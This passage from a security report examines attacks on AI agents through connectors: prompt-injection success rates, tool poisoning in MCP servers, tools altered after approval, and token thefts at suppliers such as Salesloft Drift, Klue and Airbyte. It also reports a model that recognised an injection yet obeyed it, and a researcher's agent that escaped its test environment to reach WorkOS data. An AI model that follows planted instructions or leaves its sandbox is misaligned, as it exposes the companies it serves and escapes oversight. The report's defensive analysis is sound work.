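| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not reported | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not reported | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |
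| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Not reported | Not reported | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect tests | Not reported | Not reported | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | Not reported | Not reported | 2.94% |

These rows can't be used to rank the two companies' models, because the tests differ. Even one company's results are hard to compare over time. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on coding in February and Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% in June, more likely because the test was harder than because the model was weaker. Anthropic described Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents, despite the fivefold gap in the coding figures.

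The browser-agent result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios applies to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. A company that runs the model inside another vendor's agent may not get the same protection. Even if real attacks resemble the test scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to an independent test because an outside security firm designed it, although the developer reported the scores.

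OpenAI reported that an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of attempts when the malicious text came from the user. The success rate was roughly 75 times as high when the text came through a tool, as it does with a connector. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two sets of attacks were different, but the higher rate is the more relevant one for a company that connects an agent to its mail.

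A company's chance of a breach depends not only on these percentages but also on how many attacks arrive, what the agent can reach and whether someone must approve its actions. An attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more messages. If a message worked 3% of the time and reached one agent at each of 1,000 companies, about 30 agents would follow its instructions. Real messages may succeed less often than the test attacks, and some of those 30 agents would be unable to send data out.

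The models in the table date from the summer of 2026 or earlier, and both companies have released newer ones since. In September, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reported a further improvement against indirect injection but gave no rate. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The 2026 results are consistent with that, since attacks on the best models now fail most of the time but not always.

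### Evidence of criminal use

None of the disclosures described above reports a theft from a real company, but they vary widely in how well they support the conclusion that none occurred. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in a real attack and that no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records, so it is better placed to know than any outsider, but it also has the most to lose from reporting that an attack took place.

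Radware saw no real attacks that used ShadowLeak, but the data left from OpenAI's cloud, where neither Radware nor the affected company could watch the traffic. In its statement to The Record, OpenAI confirmed the report but did not say whether anyone had used the flaw. Nudge's timeline of ForcedLeak includes no finding on whether that flaw was used. Both Nudge and Infosecurity Magazine advised companies to search their existing sales records for suspicious submissions, which suggests that nobody had ruled out earlier attacks.

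INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the Copilot Studio flaw a publication date of 22 January 2026 and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none", according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). In CISA's scheme, "none" means the assessor knew of no attacks and no public demonstration, so the rating probably predates Capsule's account of the flaw in April. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total.

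The OECD's AI-generated summary calls Capsule's two findings "incidents", which can obscure the difference between a vulnerability and an attack. The summary describes vulnerabilities that researchers discovered and names no victim.

None of these disclosures confirms criminal use against a company in 2026, but they cannot rule it out, because each covers a single flaw and criminals may have used others. A successful theft could be hard to recognise afterwards because the agent would have used a valid token during a task an employee had requested. Radware notes that from outside, the traffic looks like approved assistant activity. To distinguish theft from approved activity, an investigator would need a record of the text the model had read as well as a log of the agent's actions.

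## What can go wrong in the connector itself?

In most of the attacks described so far, the connector worked as intended. It fetched an email or a web-form entry, and the model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. But connectors can also be malicious or badly made. The developer of an MCP server can write a tool description that misleads the model, or change a tool after a company has approved it. An honest developer can make a programming mistake, or leave the server open to anyone who finds its address.

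Using connectors only from trusted firms helps a good deal against dishonest authors. It helps much less against mistakes, which trusted firms also make.

### Misleading tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, someone puts misleading instructions in a tool's description. Suppose an employee connects a weather forecast server whose description also contains an instruction for the model to fetch a file and pass it on. The weather server has no access to the company's files, but the agent does. Whoever wrote the description can therefore use every other connector the agent has.

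*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) measured how often tool poisoning works. The researchers, from the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested 18 models in 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents, and the twelfth used OpenAI's programming interface directly. In each run, the agent had a harmless task, a legitimate server with file and web tools, and a malicious server. The researchers also planted a fake secret in a folder the agent could read and set up a computer to receive it.

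With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations, which they ran from 22 to 24 July 2026. The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 combinations that remained after excluding those that could not run or failed for technical reasons.

The 22.9% success rate covers three outcomes. The fake secret reached the researchers' computer in only 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. In another 487, the agent contacted that computer without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a call that the attack was meant to produce, but nothing reached the researchers' computer. Most of those calls went to a tool on the malicious server itself, which only recorded them in the test. A real attacker's server could have kept whatever the calls contained, so the actual rate of theft probably lies between 2.8% and 22.9%.

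The success rate of attacks depended far more on the model than on the framework. It ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. Newer models were not always safer, as 43.7% of the attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3, compared with 21.6% against its predecessor. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

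Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, including the one with no framework. Two others did better by accident, Pydantic AI because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked some of the scenarios, and AG2 because it rarely completed the outgoing calls. The researchers read the frameworks' code and found none that deliberately checked tool descriptions.

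They also tested such a check with their own scanner, which rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because these named another tool. A company could use such a scanner to catch the crudest attempts, but more than half of the scenarios got past it.

All these rates assume that the company has already connected a malicious server to an agent that can read a secret and send it out. The study did not measure how often that happens. Its scenarios also come from published techniques, so some models may have done well because their training data included similar attacks.

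### Tools that change after approval

An employee approves a tool as it is on that day. The operator of a remote server can later change the code or the descriptions without altering anything on the company's side. A local server changes when someone installs an update. Most changes are improvements, and a company that had to reapprove each one would probably soon stop reading the changes.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in its information sheet on MCP, *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (2026), that a connected server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without being approved again. The sheet describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and later switched to a malicious one. The server then led the assistant to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, which came through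 a separate, legitimate server.

None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested checks whether a tool's description has changed. Such a check would take little computation. A framework could store a short fingerprint of each description when the user approves it, and stop if the fingerprint later differs. But this would not detect a change in the tool's code if the description stayed the same.

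One such change occurred in September 2025 in postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm, a public library of code packages. Someone had published it under the name of Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. According to Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. The agent still sent each message as the user had asked, so the attack did not depend on misleading a model.

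ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If both dates are right, the impostor had only two days to build trust, so users probably relied more on Postmark's name than on the package's record. Koi Security found the malicious code. According to The Stack, the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer. Anyone who had installed it still had to remove it and replace any credentials it might have leaked.

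Unlike the research demonstrations, this was a working attempt to steal from real users. Its scale is less clear, because the 1,643 downloads reported by Paubox, an email security company, can include repeat installations and automated copies, and not everyone who downloads a package sends confidential mail through it. Others have since imitated official software in the same way. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), a record in a public database of software flaws, describes a package from June 2026 that imitated the official MCP server for the PostgreSQL database and sent out the computer's name as soon as someone installed it.

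### Ordinary programming flaws

Asana, which sells project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 to let customers reach their Asana data from AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana warned customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the server. Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. It called this "maintenance" in its public status notices, which IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) preserves.

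According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), the data at risk included tasks, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. There was no outside attacker. Lyons, a reporter at The Register, notes that Asana's incident report does not explain the coding error.

Reading the consent screen carefully would not have protected an employee, because the permissions granted there only limit what the connector may do on the employee's behalf. The vendor's software still has to keep each customer's data separate. SaaS vendors had to do this long before AI, and an MCP server adds another place where that separation can fail.

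Zha and colleagues analysed the code of 10,121 MCP servers, which offered 90,200 tools, to find out how common programming flaws are. They collected 17,972 listings from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025, then removed dead links, duplicates and projects that offered no tools. Their program, which relies partly on language models, looked for ways that outside input could reach a risky operation such as running a command or opening a file. It produced 27,123 reports, about 2.7 per server.

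Each report describes a possible attack and predicts its effect, but most have not been tested. To see how many were right, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, and tested all 150 reports on them in isolated virtual machines. They confirmed 124 reports (83%), counting a report as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred. Some of the others failed only because the server needed a login or a storage service that the researchers did not have.

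The researchers say that their totals do not measure prevalence, so multiplying 27,123 by 83% to get about 22,400 flaws would be unreliable. Several reports can describe the same defect. The sample also had only 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full collection, so the 83% may not hold for the rest.

The program also missed real flaws. When the researchers switched off some of its filters, they confirmed 44 more flaws on the same 100 servers, but they also got many more false alarms. Other scanners gave very different results. Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, found 27 flaws that the researchers could confirm, and Cisco's MCP scanner, in the mode they used, found none. Anyone who quotes a number of flaws in MCP servers should therefore name the scanner used.

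What counts as a flaw is also debatable. The study assumes an attacker who can call the server's tools, and one of its examples is a server that runs any terminal command it receives. If only the employee's own agent can call that server, running commands is arguably its purpose. The server becomes dangerous when an outsider can steer the agent or reach the server directly. The study also gives unused servers the same weight as popular ones, and it examined public code, not servers in use at companies.

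Nineteen of the 124 confirmed flaws required two or more tools in sequence. When the researchers repeated these tests with only the last tool in each sequence, the predicted effect never occurred. A reviewer who checked each tool by itself could therefore easily miss such flaws. In one widely used server for controlling a web browser, a sequence of ordinary steps could send a file from the user's computer to an outside website. The vendor first replied that the report was out of scope but fixed the problem about two weeks later.

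### Missing authentication

MCP makes authentication, the check on who is calling, optional, so a server can accept requests from anyone who reaches its address. The server usually holds its own key to the system behind it. A stranger who finds an unprotected server can therefore use that key's access without misleading a model or even using one.

A survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, which Shaikh and Montaruli cite, found that 40.55% (about 3,200) had no authentication. Some of these presumably provide public information, such as weather or product manuals, for which a login would protect little. The percentage doesn't separate them from servers that give access to private data.

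An open server that is harmless at first can also become dangerous when its use changes. The NSA's information sheet gives the example of a weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later adapts to handle sensitive data about people or property at a location. The sheet also says that servers with authentication often don't distinguish between callers who may only read data and those who may change or delete it.

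### The OX Security disclosure

To start a local server, the host runs a command from its configuration. Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build MCP into their products, run whatever command the configuration contains. This is not a problem as long as only the employee or an administrator can write the configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, reports on applications that let input from outsiders into the configuration. An outsider could then run commands on the machine and access its data, passwords and keys.

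OX traced the problem to this one design choice and estimated that up to 200,000 running copies of MCP software were vulnerable. The other large numbers in its announcement measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 million | Downloads of affected software | How many are repeats or never went into use |
| Up to 200,000 | Estimated running copies | Whether an outsider can influence the configuration |
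| More than 7,000 | Servers reachable from the public internet | Whether anyone has attacked them |
| 9 of 11 | Registries that accepted OX's test submission | Whether users would have installed it |
| 6 | Live services on which OX ran commands | Whether criminals did the same |

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* puts the number of public servers at 7,374 and says that OX found them with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. For every server in that count, there were about 27 more in the estimate.

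A server is potentially vulnerable if it contains the risky design. For an attack to succeed, the application must also let outsiders' text reach the configuration, and an attacker must be able to reach the application and attempt the attack. Many of the 200,000 copies may not meet all of these conditions. For example, a server on an employee's laptop that only the employee can configure uses the same design but gives an outsider no obvious way in.

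The six live services are much stronger evidence. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the researchers as saying that the services belonged to "real companies with real paying customers". OX itself ran commands on them, so the flaw was real and reachable there, but its announcement names no victim of a criminal attack.

In a test, nine of eleven registries, the catalogues where developers look for MCP servers, accepted a malicious submission. Being listed in a registry is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked a server. Someone like the Postmark impostor would have had little trouble getting listed.

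OX also lists ten flaws in individual products, all of which it rated high or critical. When OX published, vendors had patched three of them, in LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT.

### Should the protocol or the developer prevent this?

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design. Anthropic declined and, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, said on the record only that the behaviour was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic believes the design "does represent a secure default" and leaves it to developers to check what outsiders send in. The makers of two widely used libraries, LangChain and FastMCP, gave OX similar answers.

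Anthropic has a reasonable technical case. A host cannot start a local program without running a command, and an application that lets strangers choose the command would be unsafe under any protocol. Each of the flawed products needed its own fix, whatever Anthropic did.

OX's argument is about defaults. OX went through more than 30 disclosures, and when that many projects build on the same kit and make the same mistake, it is fair to ask why the kit makes the mistake so easy. Web developers similarly kept forgetting to neutralise user input until their frameworks began doing it for them.

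OX wanted the SDKs to run only commands that were on an approved list or declared in advance. This would probably have prevented some of the flaws, but OX oversells it. OX says the change would have protected millions of users instantly, but every project would still have had to install the new SDK. One of the ten flaws OX reported, in a product called Upsonic, was a way around such a list. OX also sells software that detects this pattern in customers' code, so it gains from presenting the problem as one that affects everyone.

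OX could also have made its request to the Agentic AI Foundation, since Anthropic had given MCP to the foundation a month before OX first made contact. MCP's maintainers could still adopt a safer default, and they probably should, given how many developers got this wrong. Developers would still be responsible if their applications accepted commands from strangers.

Tool poisoning has led to a similar argument. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The MCP SDK project replied that the protection against changed tools is "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain answered that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft, responding to a report about its AutoGen framework, objected that the attacker must already control a server that AutoGen's documentation treats as trusted. The company behind Haystack, deepset, took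 a similar view but promised to clarify its documentation.

Microsoft's objection is stronger for local servers than for remote ones. A malicious local server can normally steal the employee's files without using a model, so a poisoned description adds little risk. A remote server normally receives only what the host sends it, but its operator can use a misleading description to get the agent to fetch data from the company's other systems, well beyond what the employee agreed to by connecting the server. Users can vet a server before installing it, as deepset expects, but vetting cannot cover later changes.

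### The NSA's information sheet

In its information sheet on MCP, announced on 20 May, the NSA (2026) mainly argues that companies adopted MCP faster than anyone developed a security model for it, and that the protocol's "flexible and underspecified" design leaves too much to implementers. The NSA is a government agency with no security product to sell, unlike most of the other organisations that have published on these flaws.

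The sheet sets out eight areas of concern. Several are described above, including weak access control and changes made without fresh approval. Others are that MCP does not require tokens to expire, many servers keep poor logs or none, and many fail to keep data from separate tasks apart. Legitimate but very demanding requests can also overload a server until it stops responding, and the operator may find this hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use.

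The NSA's position on responsibility falls between those of OX and Anthropic. It wants clearer specifications, and says MCP's security currently depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". But most of its nine recommendations are for the companies and developers that use MCP, since they can act without waiting for a new standard. It advises them to choose servers that are still maintained, because many popular ones have been abandoned. It also advises them to run servers locally when handling private data, restrict what each tool can access, and scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers.

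The sheet doesn't estimate how often any of these problems causes harm, and several of its real-world examples are researchers' demonstrations. It also cites the November 2025 version of the specification, which still had sessions, so its warnings about hijacked sessions mainly apply to companies that run older software.

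## How have stolen connection keys spread breaches from one company to many?

A company can lose data through a connector even if nobody has misled its agent and the connector works as intended. Each connection needs a token or an API key, which the supplier that runs the connection often stores. Anyone who steals the supplier's copy can use it to access the company's data directly. A breach that reaches a company through a supplier or a connected product is called a third-party breach. Between August 2025 and November 2026, intruders accessed customers' keys at four suppliers: Salesloft, Context.ai, Klue and Airbyte.

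### Why thieves go after suppliers

Suppose 300 companies connect the same sales chatbot to their customer databases. The chatbot's vendor then holds a token, or connection key, for each database, perhaps all in a single store. A thief who breaks into the vendor can therefore reach all 300 databases without having to get past each company's own logins and security staff. The vendor may also hold several keys for each customer, because a chatbot can connect to many tools. Salesloft's chatbot, Drift, offered connections to 58 other tools, according to CyberScoop.

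Each supplier that holds a company's tokens adds to the risk of a break-in. If a company has given tokens to 20 suppliers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one break-in is about 18%. The 1% is only an illustration. The company's own passwords and firewalls do little to lower the combined risk.

A stolen token works without a password or a second check, such as a code on a phone, because the employee already completed those steps when approving the connection. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that these tokens survive a password change, often carry broad permissions, and are rarely reviewed after the first approval. An employee who changes a password after a breach may therefore not stop the thief.

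The theft also looks like routine business, because the requests come from an app the company has approved. After the Drift thefts, Salesloft published the network addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from, so a company that knew it had a reason to look could search its logs for requests from any other address. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, therefore slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that victims could not have detected the thefts.

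An advantage of keeping many tokens in one place is that the supplier can often cancel them all at once. How much this helps depends on how soon somebody notices the theft.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. To pass on information from those chats, it needed access to the companies' other systems, especially their Salesforce databases. Salesloft held the tokens that gave Drift this access.

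According to notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. The intruder used these tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce databases. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, about four and a half months before the data thefts began.

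In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the thief mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, the thief searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services. The copied records included support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords. One stolen token could therefore lead the thief to a second system that had never been connected to Drift.

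A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 organizations potentially affected by a single intrusion. That figure counts possible victims rather than confirmed thefts. Counting break-ins would give a very different impression of the same event than counting victims.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft wrongly told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

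According to Larsen and colleagues, the stolen tokens let the thief reach only the mail accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

Drift connections that used API keys were harder to clean up. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers had to revoke each API key themselves in the other vendor's product. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some connections still to be restored. Salesforce had also cut off Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, so that product's customers lost a working connection because of the break-in at Drift. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the main product and no theft.

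Nobody has firmly established who committed the theft. A Telegram group repeatedly claimed responsibility without offering proof, and the same Google analyst told Krebs on Security (2025) that no compelling evidence linked the theft to a known group.

### Context.ai and Vercel, disclosed April 2026

The next case involved an office suite for consumers that Context.ai released in June 2025. Its AI agents built presentations and documents, and could also act in a user's other applications if the user allowed it. Context.ai held the tokens that gave the agents this access. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

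Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder got into the company's cloud environment in March 2026. Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. On 19 April, after receiving information from Vercel, it disclosed that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel as a company was not a Context.ai customer, so its security team may not have known to monitor Context.ai as a supplier.

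Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems that held customers' environment variables. These are settings an application reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. The attacker could read the ones that customers had not marked as sensitive. According to Trend Micro, variables were unmarked by default, and customers had to mark each one themselves.

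A Vercel customer could therefore lose a database password because someone at Vercel had tried an office product that the customer had never heard of. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might store 500 to 1,500 credentials. Vercel reported a much narrower theft. It first identified a limited subset of customers and later a small number of additional accounts. It also found a few compromised accounts that it believes were unrelated to this incident. Vercel closed the case on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

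Context.ai says it shut down the environment from which the intruder took the tokens, but doesn't mention revoking the tokens. A shutdown alone does not disable stolen copies. Vercel told customers to replace every key they had not marked as sensitive, and warned that deleting their Vercel projects would not be enough because the keys might still give access to other systems.

Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai's compromise, while Context.ai says Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. Both are probably right. The token would not have been stolen without the break-in, and it would have been much less useful to the attacker if the employee had granted narrower access.

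Early accounts of the Vercel breach were unreliable. Trend Micro first reported that the intruder had been inside for 22 months, then corrected this to about two. According to Trend Micro, a Vercel customer said OpenAI had warned them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, about a leaked key that existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro rightly cautions that this single public report doesn't prove Vercel knew earlier. Someone also offered supposed Vercel data for sale on a criminal forum, but Trend Micro found no verification of the seller's claims.

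### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells market intelligence, including Battlecards, a product that gives sales staff information about competitors. Its customers had connected Klue to Salesforce and other business systems, and Klue held the tokens for those connections.

According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), on 11 June an intruder used a credential for Klue's GitHub account to get into the service that handles these connections, and collected tokens, including refresh tokens for Salesforce. CrowdStrike could not establish how the intruder had obtained the credential. Huntress (2026), a security company among the affected customers, understood that Klue had created it for a trial integration and that it still worked after Klue abandoned the integration.

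Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, and Klue disabled the compromised credentials and replaced the OAuth credentials that same morning. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm ReliaQuest was the first to detect the activity and alert Klue. In both accounts, the warning came from outside Klue. Klue responded much faster than Salesloft, whose Drift tokens remained valid for 12 days after the first known theft from Salesforce, but the intruder still copied data from many companies in about a day.

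Klue switched off its connections to nine services, including HubSpot, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack. Salesforce said in its *Security Advisory* that it had also disabled the Battlecards connection and that the problem did not come from a vulnerability in its own platform. Google had said the same about Salesforce's platform after the Drift thefts. In both cases, the system was working properly, and the thief used a valid key to take the data.

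On 13 June, Klue sent customers a general alert that did not identify those that had lost data. Three days later, Huntress staff began receiving emails from the thieves, who called themselves Icarus and gave the company 48 hours to get in touch. Huntress worked out what had happened to it by going through its own Salesforce logs and those of Gong, a service that records sales calls.

FINRA (2026), the body that oversees US brokerage firms, told its members in an alert that more than a dozen organizations had confirmed they were affected. The list includes LastPass, HackerOne, Snyk and several other companies that sell security products. Their expertise did not protect data that could be accessed with a supplier's token. On 24 June, Huntress reported that a separate party claimed to have the data and had named nearly 200 companies, but Huntress could not verify this.

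The stolen data seems to have been less damaging than the list of victims suggests. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, but found no sign that the thieves had taken passwords or payment card data. Some of the files that Icarus published on 22 June had alarming names, but the one that mentioned the payment company Stripe contained almost nothing and came from an integration that Huntress had installed and never used. In *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026), John Snyder, who runs a firm that uses Huntress, said the stolen data looked like ordinary customer-database records. Sales records can still help criminals write convincing false messages, and Huntress and Jamf, another victim, warned their customers to expect some.

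By then, Klue's investigation had found no sign that the intruder had accessed the customer content stored in Klue. The intruder was evidently more interested in Klue's keys to other companies' systems than in what Klue had written about its customers' competitors.

### Airbyte, November 2026

Airbyte copies data from one business system to another, so it needs credentials for both. In *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, Airbyte's chief executive reports that an attacker got into the company's cloud service on 16 November and read some of the credentials that customers had stored there (Tricot, 2026). Two weaknesses led to the intrusion: an Airbyte MCP server with insufficient security controls, and a connector-building tool that could reach the company's internal network.

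For about 20% of its cloud customers, Airbyte either confirmed that the attacker had read their credentials or could not rule it out. Tricot doesn't say how many customers are in each group. Neither Airbyte nor the outside firm it hired found evidence that the attacker had taken the data customers were copying through the service.

The attacker first reached customers' credentials at 6.20 pm Pacific time. Staff declared a security incident about four hours later and had shut down the whole service by 4.45 the next morning. Airbyte contacted affected customers that day, but they had to revoke their own credentials in every system they had connected and then enter new ones. Tricot warns that a credential could have been misused as soon as the attacker read it and remains usable until somebody revokes it.

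On 25 November the same attacker published tampered copies of Airbyte's software on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs. For a few hours, these copies could send credentials to an outside server. They affected people who ran the free version themselves and some cloud customers' jobs. Airbyte removed the copies the same day and now says the incident is fully contained, and its outside investigators agree. That may well be true now, but the attacker could still publish under Airbyte's name eight days after the company had shut the service down.

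Customers of Airbyte Flex, a version that handles data on the customer's own computers, were not affected. This fits the explanation that central storage spread the harm, although the attacker may simply never have tried Flex.

### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral showed that an AI developer could also be exposed through the software it buys. Cathedral ran its own AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report what they find. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. The vendors' names and the specific flaws are not public, so it is unclear whether stolen tokens played any part.

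Cathedral's draft report, which The Washington Post reviewed, lists meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models among the data its agents reached. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held basic user account records and some business contact details for customers and partners. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

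The companies also disagree about how alarming this is. Cathedral warns that weak points in everyday business software can endanger even the most advanced organizations. Anthropic replies that Cathedral overstated the implications for national security. It told The Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The "12 hours" may therefore leave out these failed attempts, which also suggest that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than its suppliers' products.

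Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the programme's terms and of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting, gives both positions. An outsider cannot settle this part of the dispute without the programme's terms and a full record of what the agents did.

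Both companies have something to gain from their version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors value it at $1.4 billion only months after its founding. Anthropic has good reason to make an intrusion sound small. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), he called linking third-party applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone and thought Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better. His assessment seems fair whoever is right about the rules. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral had used the flaws.

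### Three different events behind one headline

Journalists tend to call three different kinds of event "AI breaches". In the first, a thief steals the tokens that an AI product stores. In the second, an outsider manipulates an agent with planted text, as researchers did with EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. In the third, an attacker uses AI to break in, whether or not the victim uses AI. One incident can be of more than one kind.

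| Case | Did someone steal an AI product's tokens? | Did someone manipulate an agent? | Did the attacker use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Yes | No | No sign of it |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Yes | No | Vercel's chief executive suspects so |
| Klue | Tokens stolen, but from a market intelligence product | No | No sign of it |
| Airbyte | Credentials exposed, but at a data-copying service | No sign of it | Airbyte believes so |
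| Cathedral and Anthropic | Not reported | No sign of it | Yes, in a security test |
| WorkOS | No | No sign of it | An AI agent got in, but nobody meant it to |

The Drift and Vercel thefts did not require steering a model, so better resistance to planted instructions, which AI developers measure carefully, would not have prevented either one. The thief took the Drift tokens from the cloud environment behind the chatbot, so the chatbot's answers to website visitors made no difference. Arcade.dev's *Vercel ContextAI and the OAuth hoarding problem* rules out prompt injection, a fault in a language model and a flaw in MCP as causes of the Vercel theft.

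The evidence that attackers used AI is uneven. Cathedral's case is certain because the company ran the agents itself. Airbyte found traces of an openly available framework that automates known attacks at high speed. Based on this and the timing, it believes it was caught up in a wave of attacks by autonomous AI agents. In Vercel's case, the only evidence is an inference by its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, who strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers because they moved so fast and knew Vercel's systems so well. Trend Micro cautions that inferring AI use from speed is a matter of interpretation, and that ordinary scripts could explain some of the speed. In its own bulletin, Vercel calls the attacker highly sophisticated and doesn't mention AI.

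Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, published on 4 November 2026, uses "AI-linked" for two different categories, the theft of access tokens for AI services and the use of AI-assisted hacking tools. Two days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported that a security researcher's AI agent had escaped its test environment and accessed the company's sales and support data without authorization, and that there was no malicious intent.

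AI products probably make the old weakness behind these token thefts more common, but the cases are too few to show by how much. An agent that acts in someone's mail, files and calendar needs more access than a program that does one job, and the Vercel employee's "Allow All" grant went to a product of that kind. Every AI tool that employees try can also add another supplier that stores tokens. However, Klue's customers suffered much the same theft through a product for looking up competitors.

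## What changes when agents hand work to other agents?

An outsider who plants text for an agent that works alone can affect only what that agent can reach. If several agents share the work, text that one of them reads can lead another to act with access the first one lacks. The company then has to consider what the agents can do together as well as what each can do alone.

### Common arrangements

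In one popular design, an orchestrator sends each part of an employee's request to a specialist agent with its own instructions and tools. The specialist returns its result, usually as text, and the orchestrator decides what to do next. ServiceNow, which sells software for IT support and other internal services, offers an orchestrator that coordinates specialist agents across departments.

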